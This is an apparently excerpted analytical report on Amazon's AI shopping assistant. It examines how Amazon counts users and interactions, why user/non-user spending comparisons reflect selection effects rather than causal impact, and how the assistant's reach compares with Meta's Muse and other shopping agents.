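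Retail Dive's reading is still more likely to be correct. Elsewhere in the same results, Amazon writes "quarter-over-quarter" when it means growth over three months, as it does for its ultra-fast delivery service, Amazon Now. Also, if the number of users had nearly doubled in one quarter, growth over the whole year would probably have been even higher, and Amazon would have had good reason to publish that figure instead.

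The yearly counts are fairly consistent with this. They rose by about 40% between October 2025 and July 2026, even with the longer window, while active users nearly doubled over a slightly different period. When a monthly or quarterly audience grows faster than the yearly one, it is most likely because occasional users are returning more often. The difference in growth doesn't establish whether they come for the assistant or just keep encountering it in the search bar.

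### What an interaction might be

Amazon does not define an interaction in its second-quarter results, and Jassy did not define one in his prepared remarks in October 2025 or July 2026. A customer who asks for a laptop, has the assistant compare two and then sets a price alert could account for one interaction if Amazon counts conversations, or three if it counts requests. If Amazon also counted every AI overview that appears on a screen, the same customer could add several more before asking anything.

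A vague unit distorts a growth rate less than a total if the definition stays the same. If Amazon counted requests in both years, interactions did multiply by 6.7, even if requests are a poor measure. But Amazon merged two products between the two quarters. If the later count includes anything the earlier one left out, such as shopping by voice, part of the 570% increase comes from a change in what Amazon counts.

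Some of the growth could also come from things customers already did that Amazon did not previously count. When an American customer types a question into the search bar, Amazon may now count an interaction that it would not have counted before May. This would help to explain why interactions grew so much faster than users after the merger, when the year before they had grown only somewhat faster. It would also fit the rise from fivefold to 6.7-fold growth, because the new search bar was in place for about half of the second quarter and all of the third. Amazon has not published a breakdown by entry point, which would show how much of the growth came this way.

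The timing of Prime Day, Amazon's big annual sale, worked in the other direction. In 2025 the sale fell entirely in the third quarter, but in 2026 most large countries had it in the second quarter. Amazon calculates that this shift took about four percentage points off its third-quarter growth in net sales. People presumably ask a shopping assistant more questions during a sale, so the shift probably also made the 570% somewhat lower than it would otherwise have been. By the same logic, it raised the second-quarter figures for both users and interactions. Neither effect is likely to be large next to growth of several hundred per cent.

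Growth of that size is also easier from a small base. Interactions in the third quarter of 2025 were 3.1 times those of a year earlier, and a year later they had multiplied by another 6.7. That makes about 21 times as many as in the third quarter of 2024, if Amazon counted the same way throughout. But Rufus had opened to all American customers only in July 2024, so the comparison starts from the product's first summer. Amazon has published growth rates for interactions but no total, so the actual number can't be calculated from them.

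### Who else has measured it

All the figures in this series come from Amazon. Herrera attributes the 400 million to Jassy and gives no outside estimate, and Retail Dive also attributes the 350 million to him.

Amazon cites outside measurement for some of its other audiences. In its October 2025 results, it credits the research company Nielsen for finding that *Thursday Night Football* averaged 15.3 million viewers on Prime Video. In the same list, it gives the 250 million figure for Rufus without crediting an outside source. Television has long had independent audience measurement because advertisers want numbers that the broadcaster didn't produce.

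The count is probably accurate by whatever definition Amazon uses, because a listed company that gives investors false figures risks lawsuits and regulatory action. The doubt is about the definition, which Amazon can choose and, within limits, change.

An outside company would also find this assistant unusually hard to measure. It could survey people about whether they had used Alexa for Shopping, but many would know the product as Rufus or not realise they had used it. It could track volunteers' phone activity to see who opened the chat window. Use through the search bar would be harder to count, because questions to the assistant and ordinary searches begin in the same box, and Amazon's software sorts one from the other.

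## Whether the assistant makes people spend more

Amazon has announced that people who use its shopping assistant are more likely to buy something than people who don't, and that they place larger orders. It has also estimated how many billions of dollars in sales the assistant adds. Amazon didn't include an experiment or describe its method in any of these announcements. Most of the figures compare shoppers who used the assistant with shoppers who didn't, and the two groups probably already differed before the first group used it.

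### The claims and who they compare

| Announced | Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Rufus users 60% more likely to complete a purchase | Shopping trips with Rufus and, presumably, trips without it |
| 30 October 2025 | Rufus on track for over $10 billion in incremental annualised sales | Actual sales and an estimate of sales without Rufus |
| 5 February 2026 | Nearly $12 billion in incremental annualised sales | The same |
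| 30 July 2026 | Alexa for Shopping users spend over 40% more per order | US customers who use it and US customers who don't |
| 29 October 2026 | Alexa for Shopping users spend 50% more per order | The same |

The 60% is a relative difference. If 10 of every 100 shopping trips without Rufus ended in a purchase, 16 of every 100 with Rufus would. In the *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript*, Jassy applies the figure to customers who use Rufus during a shopping trip, but does not say whom he is comparing them with. He repeated it in February 2026 without mentioning shopping trips. PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending* quotes him: "customers who used Rufus are about 60% more likely to complete a purchase". That could describe a single visit or a customer's behaviour over a longer period.

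The claims from July and October 2026 are about the size of an order, not total spending per customer. Someone who places one $90 order a month spends 50% more per order than someone who places a $60 order every week, but far less over the year. It is also unclear whether Amazon counts everything a user of the assistant buys or only the orders that the assistant helped with.

In July, Amazon cited the 40% figure as an example of how Alexa "continues to drive meaningful momentum for the business". On the call that day, Jassy said that "everywhere Alexa goes, it drives momentum for the business" (Retail Dive, 2026). The word "drive" implies that the assistant causes the extra spending, which a comparison between users and non-users can't establish. In October, Constantin and Herrera both reported the 50% figure as a comparison, without saying that the assistant caused the difference.

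### How an assistant with no effect can have bigger spenders

People may turn to the assistant when they are already planning a large or difficult purchase. Shoppers are more likely to want advice when buying a laptop than when reordering dog food.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Every order at a shop is worth either $120 or $40, and the shop's assistant has no effect on what anyone buys. People tend to consult the assistant about expensive things, so 40% of its users' orders are worth $120, compared with 10% of non-users' orders.

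| Invented shop | Orders worth $120 | Orders worth $40 | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40% | 60% | $72 |
| Non-users | 10% | 90% | $48 |

The shop's users spend 50% more per order, the same gap that Amazon reported in October 2026, although the assistant changes nothing. This is a selection effect, a difference between users and non-users that existed before the users tried the product. If the shop compared only large orders, it would find no gap, because users and non-users both pay $120 for them.

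The gap can also widen without the assistant getting any better at selling. If 34% of users' orders had been large three months earlier, their average would have been $67.20, 40% more than the non-users' $48. A slightly different mix of purchases can therefore move the gap from 40% to 50%.

Amazon put the assistant in its main search bar in May 2026, which should have brought in many people with ordinary errands. If the gap came only from people seeking advice on big purchases, one might expect it to shrink as those ordinary shoppers joined, but the reported gap grew. The assistant may have raised some orders, or the people who still don't use it may mostly be those who open the app to reorder basics such as toothpaste, and the published figures fit both explanations.

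The 60% claim has a similar problem. Someone who asks whether a jacket is machine washable has already found a jacket, and is probably closer to buying one than someone who is browsing. A longer visit also gives a person more time to ask a question and to buy something.

Selection can also lower the purchase rate among people who use the assistant. Customers who know which printer ink they need will usually buy it without asking anything, while someone who can't decide between two printers may ask several questions and leave. Others use the assistant only to chase a refund. The 60% figure probably still overstates the effect, because so many visits to an online shop are casual browsing, but that is a judgement about shoppers in general and doesn't come from Amazon's figures.

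### What would show an effect

The most convincing test would be to give the assistant to a random half of customers and withhold it from the rest. People who were already about to buy a laptop would then fall roughly evenly into the two halves, so any difference in spending larger than chance would produce must come from the assistant.

Suppose the invented shop runs this test, and users of the assistant normally place half of all its orders. The shop's average order is $60. In the group without the assistant, people who would have consulted it still place their large orders, so the average there is also $60 and the shop correctly finds no effect.

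For this to work, the shop has to compare everyone who had access to the assistant, including those who ignored it, with everyone who did not. If it counted only the people who used the assistant, the selection effect would return.

Amazon is well placed to run such a test because it decides who sees the assistant. It introduced Rufus and the AI overviews in stages, and if it randomly chose which customers got them first, it may already have the data it needs.

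A weaker method is to compare the same customers before and after they start using the assistant. This removes lasting differences between people, such as income, but not differences in timing. A customer who usually places $40 orders might first try the assistant when they need a $120 coffee machine. The comparison would then suggest that the assistant had tripled their spending. Amazon could reduce this problem by also tracking, over the same weeks, similar customers who had not yet started using the assistant. That would at least account for Christmas and sales.

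### How Amazon estimates effects without an experiment

Amazon also has a statistical method for estimating how much extra spending results from a customer's action, such as signing up for a programme, when it cannot run an experiment. *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions* (More, Kotwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The five researchers, who all worked at Amazon, write that practical or legal constraints rule out experiments for many such actions.

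The method starts from the equation Y = βD + g(X) + ε. Y is the customer's spending, for example over the next 365 days, and D records whether the customer took the action. X is what Amazon already knows about the customer, typically about 2,000 features, and g(X) is the spending those features predict. ε covers everything else. The method aims to find β, the spending that the action adds.

One machine-learning model predicts each customer's spending from X, and a second predicts how likely the customer is to take the action. The researchers subtract each prediction from the actual result. They check whether customers who took the action despite a low predicted chance also spent more than predicted. The slope of that relationship is β.

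This method is much better than a plain comparison of users and non-users, but it assumes "selection on observables", meaning that the data include everything that affects both the action and the spending. Amazon knows what a customer bought last year, but it may not know that the customer has just rented an unfurnished flat. If that person asks the assistant about beds and lamps and then buys them, the method could credit the assistant with purchases that the move made necessary.

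The results can also depend heavily on technical choices. For one action, More and colleagues estimated a value of about 240 after they excluded customers whose predicted chance of taking the action was close to zero or one, and rescaled the rest. Without those steps, the estimate was 844, with a confidence interval from about −244 to 1,932, which is too wide to show that the action increased spending. The method agreed with Amazon's older one in 86% of cases across more than 100 actions. This agreement is reassuring about the calculations, but it doesn't test the assumption that both methods need.

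The researchers kept the names of the actions confidential, so their paper does not establish whether Amazon has applied the method to Rufus. It does show that Amazon has more careful methods than the comparisons it announces to investors.

### The $10 billion estimate

The $10 billion figure that Jassy gave in October 2025 was for incremental sales, meaning sales that would not have happened without the assistant. Unlike the 40%, 50% and 60%, it is therefore a claim about the assistant's effect. Jassy did not say in his prepared remarks how Amazon had estimated it.

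"Annualised" normally means that a company has projected sales from a shorter period over a full year at the same pace. At $10 billion a year, Rufus would have been adding about $833 million a month. It may have added less than $10 billion in 2025 as a whole, especially if its use was growing quickly.

Amazon (2026) raised the estimate with its fourth-quarter results, reporting that Rufus had helped deliver "nearly $12 billion in incremental annualized sales last year". That could mean the total for 2025 or the annual rate reached by December. Amazon's July 2026 release contains no newer estimate, and neither Constantin nor Herrera reports one from October.

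*Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* (Smith, 2025) gives the only detailed account of the method behind the $10 billion figure. According to Smith, the figure comes from an internal Amazon metric called "downstream impact", and Amazon tracks purchases for seven days after a customer interacts with Rufus. Smith does not give a source for this, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from Amazon would be.

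If the account is right, a customer who asks Rufus about a coffee grinder on Monday and buys one on Saturday falls within the seven days Amazon tracks, but may have intended to buy a grinder all along. To get from tracked sales to incremental sales, Amazon has to subtract the purchases that would have happened anyway, and Smith does not explain how it does so. Even a sale that Rufus did bring about within the week might have happened later without it.

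Downstream impact also has a poor record inside Amazon. *The Wall Street Journal* investigated the metric in a July 2024 article, which Kanebridge News republished as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*. A team of economists developed it in 2011 to value a product by what customers later spend elsewhere at Amazon. The metric works well for the Kindle, because people who buy an e-reader usually buy e-books for it, but it worked badly for Echo speakers, which people mostly used for free functions such as timers and the weather.

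The article describes two ways the numbers could be too high. People familiar with the devices business said its team would give senior managers the top end of a range of estimates. Former executives said two teams could also claim the same revenue. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, both product teams could take credit for part of the subscription. The devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, while downstream impact made it look healthier inside Amazon.

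Jassy seems to have been wary of the metric. After he became chief executive in 2021, he often asked managers to show how their products could become profitable without it, according to Kanebridge News. Amazon defended the general idea, telling GeekWire that the way its businesses "help each other grow" is one of several lenses it uses to measure them. This doesn't show that the Rufus estimate is wrong. Amazon may have improved the metric since, and using Rufus is more closely tied to buying something than setting a kitchen timer is. But it is a reason to see the method before relying on the estimate.

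### Is the estimate plausible?

The $12 billion estimate is not absurdly large. Amazon's North American and international segments, which include its stores, had net sales of $588.2 billion in 2025, and $12 billion is about 2% of that. The true share may be lower. Net sales include only Amazon's fees on other merchants' goods, so if the $12 billion includes the full price of those goods, it should be compared with a larger total.

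The estimate was $10 billion for 250 million customers in the October 2025 announcement and nearly $12 billion for more than 300 million in the February 2026 one. Both work out to about $40 a year per user, or one extra purchase for someone who shops at Amazon regularly.

Amazon has not published total sales on shopping trips with Rufus, which would help show whether it treated the whole 60% gap as an effect of Rufus. If it did, and if orders were the same size with and without Rufus, the $12 billion would imply a total of $32 billion, made up of $20 billion that would have happened anyway plus 60% more. If the total was much higher, Amazon must have credited Rufus with less than the full gap, which would suggest that it had tried to correct for selection.

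Smith also cites an earlier Business Insider report on internal plans in which Amazon forecast that Rufus would indirectly contribute more than $700 million to operating profit in 2025 and $1.2 billion by 2027. The forecasts included revenue from ads in Rufus's answers, so Amazon can profit from the assistant even if shoppers don't buy more.

Even a correct estimate of incremental sales would not show that people spend more overall. A customer who buys a kettle at Amazon because Rufus answered a question might otherwise have bought the same kettle at Walmart, in which case Amazon gains a sale but the customer's total spending doesn't change.

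### What randomised experiments at another retailer found

The best published evidence comes from a company other than Amazon. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) reports seven randomised experiments on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms, where people in more than 100 countries and regions buy mostly from small sellers. The experiments ran between September 2023 and June 2024, with samples ranging from tens of thousands to tens of millions of customers or products.

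The experiment closest to Alexa for Shopping tested a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought anything. It raised sales by 16.3%, the largest effect in the study. On the same platform, using generative AI to interpret search queries and write product descriptions typically raised sales by 2% to 3%. The researchers found no detectable effect in advertising.

The gains came mainly from more people buying. The share of shoppers who made a purchase (the conversion rate) rose by 1% to 22%, while the average basket value stayed about the same. New, less active and lower-spending customers responded most strongly.

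One of the study's five researchers worked for the platform during the project, and two others were paid or unpaid consultants to it. Random assignment makes it hard for these ties to produce a false effect, but they could influence which experiments a company allows researchers to publish.

These results suggest that a shopping assistant can increase sales, but the 16.3% figure is probably too high for Amazon. The control group in the chatbot experiment had no live or interactive help before a purchase, while Amazon customers without the assistant still have detailed listings, many reviews and years of experience with the store. Shoppers on the cross-border platform also often deal with sellers in another language, which gives a chatbot more problems to solve. If inexperienced customers benefit most, the effect should be smaller at a store where most customers are regulars.

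Other differences suggest that Alexa for Shopping could have a larger effect than the AI the platform tested. That AI dates from 2023 and 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Alexa for Shopping can also fill a basket or place an order, which a chatbot that only answers questions cannot do.

Amazon's claims about order size are the hardest to reconcile with the experiments. If Alexa for Shopping works like the platform's chatbot, it should lead to more orders of roughly the usual size, and most of the 40% or 50% gap would be a selection effect. Amazon's assistant might instead make orders larger, for example by suggesting accessories, but it also has features that should make them cheaper, such as price alerts and automatic buying when a price drops. Meta's figure for Muse, an average purchase of more than $200, is equally weak evidence that an agent makes people spend more.

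The 60% claim does concern conversion, the outcome that changed in the experiments. It is nearly three times the largest increase that Fang and colleagues found, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. When an experiment averages over everyone with access to a tool, people who never use it lower the average effect. If only a third of shoppers with access used an assistant, and it made them 60% more likely to buy, the average increase would be about 20%, assuming that users and non-users were otherwise equally likely to buy. So the experiments don't rule out an effect as large as 60% among users.

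Higher sales are also a poor measure of how well an assistant serves customers, since a pushy salesperson can raise them too. Fang and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after the purchase and found that customers did not return more products or give lower ratings. In its February and July 2026 releases, Amazon does not report returns or ratings for purchases made with its assistant.

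## How the use of rival agents compares

Amazon's assistant almost certainly reaches more people than Muse, the rival agent with the most detailed published figures. On the simplest calculation, 160 people had used Alexa for Shopping by October 2026 for every one who had shopped with Muse, but that ratio is a poor guide to how the two compare. Few people let any outside agent place an order, even during the Black Friday sales.

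### What Zuckerberg said about Muse

In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the transcript of a call with analysts on 21 October, Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and about 25% of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of the people using Muse shopped with it, and their average purchase was over $200.

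Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that a quarter of Muse's adopters use it daily, which is a stronger claim than Zuckerberg's. If all 10 million people used Muse every fourth day, 25% of them would use it on any given day, but none would use it daily.

Osmonbekov also quotes Zuckerberg's remark that "this is more than twice the level that Threads started at" directly after the 10 million figure, which makes it sound as if Muse had signed up more than twice as many people as Threads, Meta's text-based social network. That can't be right, because Threads passed 100 million sign-ups within a week of its 2023 launch. In the transcript, the remark follows the figures on daily use and retention (how many people keep using the app), where it makes more sense.

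Shopping can be the most common use of Muse even if most users don't shop with it. Zuckerberg would presumably have said so if more than half did, so most people using Muse in October probably didn't. He also did not define shopping, so someone who asked Muse to compare tents and then bought nothing might count.

Outside data supports the $200 average. Forter screens online shops' orders for fraud and tracks those placed by AI agents. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026), named after Black Friday and Cyber Monday, puts Muse's average order with these shops at $229 between 1 September and 29 November. But a typical order is probably smaller. Across all the agents Forter tracks, the average over those 90 days was $237, yet 72% of orders came to less than $200. A minority of expensive orders raises the average, and travel bookings, which average $509, are probably a large part of that.

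Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in Muse's first week because people were spending more than anyone expected. He did not say what the limits had been or how far they rose, so the remark can't be used to estimate sales.

### One Muse shopper for every 160 Alexa users

A quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million, and Amazon's 400 million is 160 times that. The quarter, the 10 million and the 400 million are all minimums, since Zuckerberg and Amazon both said "more than", so the ratio would be imprecise even if the two companies had counted the same thing.

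The 2.5 million may be too high. Zuckerberg was describing a quarter of the people who "are using" Muse, and some of those who set it up have surely stopped. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal Meta data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, more than 4 million people were using Muse in some way at least once a week, and more than 3 million of them gave it at least one instruction. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday*, takes Zuckerberg to have meant a quarter of weekly users. A quarter of 4 million is 1 million shoppers, or one for every 400 users of Amazon's assistant. Zuckerberg didn't mention weekly users, though, and there may have been more than 4 million of them by the time he spoke.

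The calculation also compares Muse's shoppers with everyone who used Amazon's assistant, including people who only asked where their parcel was. The ratio of everyone who had set up Muse to everyone who used Amazon's assistant is 1 to 40.

### Six weeks against a year

When Zuckerberg gave his figures, Muse had been available for 43 days. Amazon counted users over 12 months, about eight and a half times as long. Scaling Muse's 2.5 million shoppers to 12 months gives only a rough estimate of about 21 million, or 1 Muse shopper for every 19 Alexa users. That estimate is too high because many of the same people would come back in later weeks, but Muse's rapid growth could make it too low.

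Meta's count also covered only the United States and Canada, while Amazon's includes customers elsewhere. If half of Amazon's 400 million lived in those two countries, the ratio there would be 1 to 80. Muse opened in the European Union only on 7 December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), so the October count doesn't include users from a launch there.

Muse also takes more effort to start using. A person has to hear about it, install an app or go to its website, set up an agent and give it a way to pay. Alexa for Shopping is already in the search bar that Amazon's customers use. That placement is a commercial advantage for Amazon, but it also partly explains the gap in users, so the gap is weak evidence of which one people would choose if both were equally easy to reach.

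A person can set up Muse on the day it launches and never open it again, so setting up an agent doesn't show that someone uses it. Amazon's count of customers who "used" its assistant sounds stricter, but without a definition of "used" it may not be.

These choices change the ratio enormously.

| Muse | Alexa for Shopping | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million shoppers, a quarter of 4 million weekly users | 400 million users in 12 months | 1 to 400 |
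| 2.5 million shoppers, a quarter of 10 million set-ups | 400 million users in 12 months | 1 to 160 |
| 10 million people who had set it up | 400 million users in 12 months | 1 to 40 |
| 10 million people who had set it up | 33 million users in an average month, the fewest that a yearly total of 400 million allows | About 1 to 3 |

The last row rests on assumptions that strongly favor Muse. It counts everyone who had set up Muse as an active user and assumes that each customer who used Amazon's assistant did so in only one month of the year. Amazon's assistant still has more users, so its lead is fairly secure, though nobody outside the two companies can tell how large it is.

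### Muse's growth since October

The newest figure for Muse, from the bank J.P. Morgan, is 20 million downloads. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, shared it on 29 November, according to Faisal. The first 10 million downloads took nearly 40 days and the next 10 million about 28. If the bank counted from launch day, Muse reached 20 million in mid-November, and the total was already higher when Wang shared the figure. The app-analytics company Sensor Tower recorded 600,000 downloads on 22 November, the most in a single day.

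Downloads are a looser measure than set-ups. Someone who installs Muse on a phone and a tablet may count twice, and someone who deletes it after a minute still counts. But the two numbers were close in October. J.P. Morgan put the ten-millionth download at around 17 October, four days before Zuckerberg announced more than 10 million set-ups. People may have made some of those set-ups on the web without downloading anything.

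If set-ups have kept pace with downloads and a quarter of the people who set Muse up shop with it, Muse had about 5 million shoppers by mid-November. The ratio of Muse shoppers to Alexa for Shopping users would then have gone from 1:160 to 1:80 in less than a month, so a comparison with a ten-week-old product can quickly go out of date. This is an extrapolation, and people who joined in November may be less keen on shopping by agent than the early adopters were.

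### ChatGPT, Google and the other agents

Total user numbers are even less helpful for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, because many people use these general assistants for homework or work emails and never shop with them. The number of orders is a better basis for comparison, and Forter's data covers several agents in the same week.

The table lists Forter's figures for the week of Black Friday next to the user counts. An agent's share of orders can't be converted into a number of users, so the percentages can only be compared with each other.

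| Service | Figure | Unit | Window | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa for Shopping | Over 400 million | Customers who used it | 12 months | 29 October 2026 | Constantin |
| Muse | Over 10 million | People in the US and Canada who set it up | 8 September to 21 October 2026 | 21 October 2026 | Meta |
| Muse | Over 4 million | People who used it in some way | One week | A few weeks after launch | The Information |
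| Muse | 20 million | Downloads | Since 8 September 2026 | 29 November 2026 | Faisal |
| Muse | 53% | Share of agents' orders | 23 to 29 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Forter |
| Grok | 19% | Share of agents' orders | 23 to 29 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Forter |
| ChatGPT | 18% | Share of agents' orders | 23 to 29 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Forter |
| Instinct | 6% | Share of agents' orders | 23 to 29 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Forter |
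| ChatGPT Agent | 2% | Share of agents' orders | 23 to 29 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Forter |
| Google | 2% | Share of agents' orders | 23 to 29 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Forter |

Muse placed more than half of the agents' orders in its first holiday season. OpenAI's two entries in Forter's list together accounted for about 20%. Forter doesn't list Dots, OpenAI's newer agent, separately.

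Perplexity is missing from Forter's list, although the shares of the six agents on it add up to 100%. Perplexity's agent may place very few orders with Forter's customers. Or Forter may mistake some of the agent's orders for ordinary ones, because Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the shopper's computer and its visits may look much like the shopper's own.

The agents also differ in how they pay. ChatGPT and Google use commerce protocols, technical standards that let a shop give an agent direct access to its checkout. Grok, Instinct and ChatGPT Agent use the shop's normal pages, as Muse does. An agent that uses a protocol can buy only from shops that support it, which may partly explain why Google placed only one agent order in 50.

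Agents that use normal pages quickly overtook those that use protocols on Forter's network. They placed 15% of agents' orders in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23 November. The total number of agents' orders rose about 16-fold over roughly the same period. For every 100 orders in early September, 15 went through normal pages and 85 through protocols. By late November, there were about 1,280 through normal pages and 320 through protocols. Protocol orders therefore nearly quadrupled even as their share fell, while orders through normal pages grew about 85-fold.

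ChatGPT's share also fell, from 25% over the whole 90 days to 18% in the final week. Because the total was growing so fast, ChatGPT probably still placed more orders in late November than in September. Muse's success seems to have come mostly from new orders by agents rather than from taking existing ones from ChatGPT.

Walmart's assistant would be a better match for Alexa for Shopping than any of these, because both belong to a large retailer and customers come across them in a store where they already shop. Comparing the two would avoid setting a new app against a built-in feature, but the figures would still need to cover the same time period and use the same definition of a user.

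The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that brands with their own AI shopping agents increased their sales 69% faster than traditional retailers during Cyber Week, the week around Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That could mean, for example, growth of 16.9% rather than 10%. The gap may also be a selection effect, since companies that adopt AI early may already have been growing faster.

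### Choosing with AI and buying through an agent

More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, or 0.016% (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). Reports on AI shopping often mix choosing with AI and ordering through an agent, which makes it easy to mistake widespread use of AI for widespread use of agents.

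Forter distinguishes three measures. Suppose someone wants an air fryer and asks ChatGPT which one to get. If they click a link in the answer and land on a shop's website, their visit is AI-referred traffic. If they buy the air fryer, the sale is AI-influenced, even if they ignored the link and bought it somewhere else. Forter counts an agentic order only if they tell an agent to order it and the agent completes the purchase.

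The first two measures give much larger numbers. The Agile Brand Guide reports that one in five shoppers began their Cyber Week shopping with AI. This is compatible with Manic's "more than half", since plenty of people start with a shop or a search engine and ask an AI later. According to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026), the business software company Salesforce found that AI traffic in the United States rose 67%. The increase is presumably from the previous year's sales. Like Amazon's 570% growth in interactions, the figure is a growth rate and doesn't show how much traffic there was.

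Growth rates for agents are even higher. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reported in October that Cheq, a cybersecurity company that verifies shopping agents, had recorded a 100-fold rise in their traffic. On Forter's network, agents' orders from 26 to 30 November were 197 times the level of the 2025 holiday season. Faisal had put the multiple at 115, also using Forter's data. Forter updates its figures live, and the multiple can change a lot in a few days because agents placed so few orders in 2025.

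Forter approved orders worth $9.9 billion over those five days, which is roughly 100 million orders at the $98 average for direct purchases. If Manic's ratio holds and agents placed one in 6,150 of them, they placed about 16,000, and Muse's 53% would be fewer than 9,000. The true numbers could be quite different, since Manic's ratio may not apply to Forter's customers, but growth of almost 200-fold can still mean a very small number of orders.

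Agents make up less than 1% of the traffic to retailers' websites, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain that Faisal cites. This figure and the earlier ones support Jassy's remark on the October call that few customers were doing much shopping through outside agents yet.

Muse's share depends on whether one measures activity or orders. *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company HUMAN Security attributed about 70% of agents' activity in online retail to Muse at the peak of Cyber Week. Forter attributes 53% of agents' orders to Muse. Both figures can be right, because Muse has to open many pages to find and buy a product, while an agent that uses a protocol may need to visit very few, so Muse will produce more traffic per order. Many of its visits may also end without a purchase. The two companies also have different customers,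 which could account for some of the gap.

Forter, HUMAN Security and Cheq sell services that help businesses deal with bots or fraud, so they benefit when retailers worry about agents or take an interest in them. Forter uses the same page to advise shops not to block agents along with other bots. These interests call for some caution about which numbers the companies choose to publish. Their figures are still more useful for comparing agents than the AI companies' own, because each of the three can observe several agents at once. The main technical weakness of the figures is that they miss agents that pass for human shoppers.

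Lack of trust probably explains part of the gap between how many people use AI to choose products and how many use it to buy them. Most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026). Shoppers can check a recommendation against the reviews before paying, but they have to return a bad purchase. Agents are also new, and some of the largest shops bar them, including eBay, according to Faisal. The low number of orders therefore isn't a reliable measure of how many people would be willing to use one.

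Amazon's 400 million is closer in kind to the "more than half" than to the one in 6,150, because it includes people who asked a question and then placed the order themselves. The nearest equivalent to Forter's measure would be the number of orders the assistant completed through functions such as Auto-Buy, which can't be worked out from the 400 million. Comparing Amazon's total with the number of orders Muse placed would mean comparing a count of people who got help to a count of purchases that software made.

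### The orders Muse could not place

Muse's figures also leave out almost everything its users might have bought at Amazon. The block kept the agent out of the store for about 31 of the 43 days before Zuckerberg's announcement and was still in force during the Black Friday sales. The figures therefore don't measure how many of Amazon's customers would use Muse there if they had the choice.

It isn't clear how many orders Muse lost this way. Some people who sent it to Amazon and got the pop-up notice probably told it to try Walmart or Best Buy, which Herrera lists among the partners that welcome Muse. Those purchases still count towards Muse's total. Others presumably gave up on Muse and shopped on Amazon themselves. If they typed a question into the search bar, they may have become users of Alexa for Shopping, so the block could have added a few people to Amazon's count while keeping Muse's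 lower.

Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, which began the day after the block, and orders placed by agents that week were up 229% on a month earlier. This is weak evidence that the block sent Muse's users to other stores, because it is at least as likely that Forter had only just learned to recognise the agent, which was then two weeks old.

The two groups of users also overlap. Someone who asks Alexa for Shopping about printer ink and has Muse order shoes from another shop would appear in both companies' figures. The two agents are not really rivals for that person, who uses each in a different store.

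Better evidence would come from a store where customers can use either kind of assistant. Walmart is the obvious candidate because it accepts Muse and has its own assistant. If Walmart published how many orders came through each, the numbers would show which one shoppers use when the retailer allows both. Walmart's assistant would still have the advantage of being built into the store, though, and Walmart's customers may not want the same things as Amazon's. The only direct test for Amazon would be to allow Muse into its own store and count the orders that came through it.

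## Amazon's case that its own assistant is better

Jassy expects Alexa for Shopping to do better than outside agents without such a test. On the October 2026 results call, he told analysts that few customers were doing much shopping through outside agents. He blamed the experience, which he called "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly". He argued that Amazon's assistant has an advantage because it already has access to customers' purchase histories, delivery addresses and payment details. It would therefore be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon", as Constantin quotes him.

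Jassy was speaking to investors and did not name Muse. Herrera sums up his message to them as don't worry about bots invading the store. Jassy also said that Amazon expected to work with horizontal agents, so he was not arguing for keeping them out permanently.

His prediction could come true even if Amazon's assistant isn't better. People might mostly use Alexa for Shopping at Amazon because it gives the best advice, or because Amazon puts it in the search bar and turns other agents away. Only the first would be a reason for a shopper to prefer it.

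### What Jassy said a year earlier

Jassy's criticism was easier to check in October 2025. On that month's earnings call, John Blackledge of the investment bank TD Cowen asked him how Amazon would serve customers who buy from it through agents. None of the other six analysts on the call asked about shopping agents. According to the *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript*, Jassy replied that outside agents offered no personalisation and had no shopping history, that their delivery estimates were "frequently wrong" and that their prices were "often wrong". He gave no error rates and did not say which agents he meant.

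He also compared agents to search engines, which were once a new way to discover products. Retailers and search companies had to work out how to deal with each other, and he expected the same with agents. Amazon was already in talks with some agent makers and expected to form partnerships over time, if the customer experience improved and the two sides found "the right exchange value".

Jassy did not define that exchange in his answer. It could mean that an agent's maker pays Amazon a fee, shows Amazon's ads or brings in customers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere, so the phrase gives an outside company little idea of what it would have to offer.

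Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner* (2025) reported that Amazon had changed its website's code to block AI bots, while OpenAI was making deals with Etsy, Walmart and Shopify that let people buy inside ChatGPT. The day after Jassy's friendly remarks about partnership, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity the letter demanding that it keep its agents out of the store.

| Date | What Jassy criticised | What he said about working with outside agents |
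|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | No personalisation or shopping history, wrong prices and delivery estimates | Amazon was in talks and expected to form partnerships over time |
| 29 October 2026 | An experience "still not great" and no more convenient than going to the retailer | Amazon anticipated working with them but expected its own assistant to be the main one |
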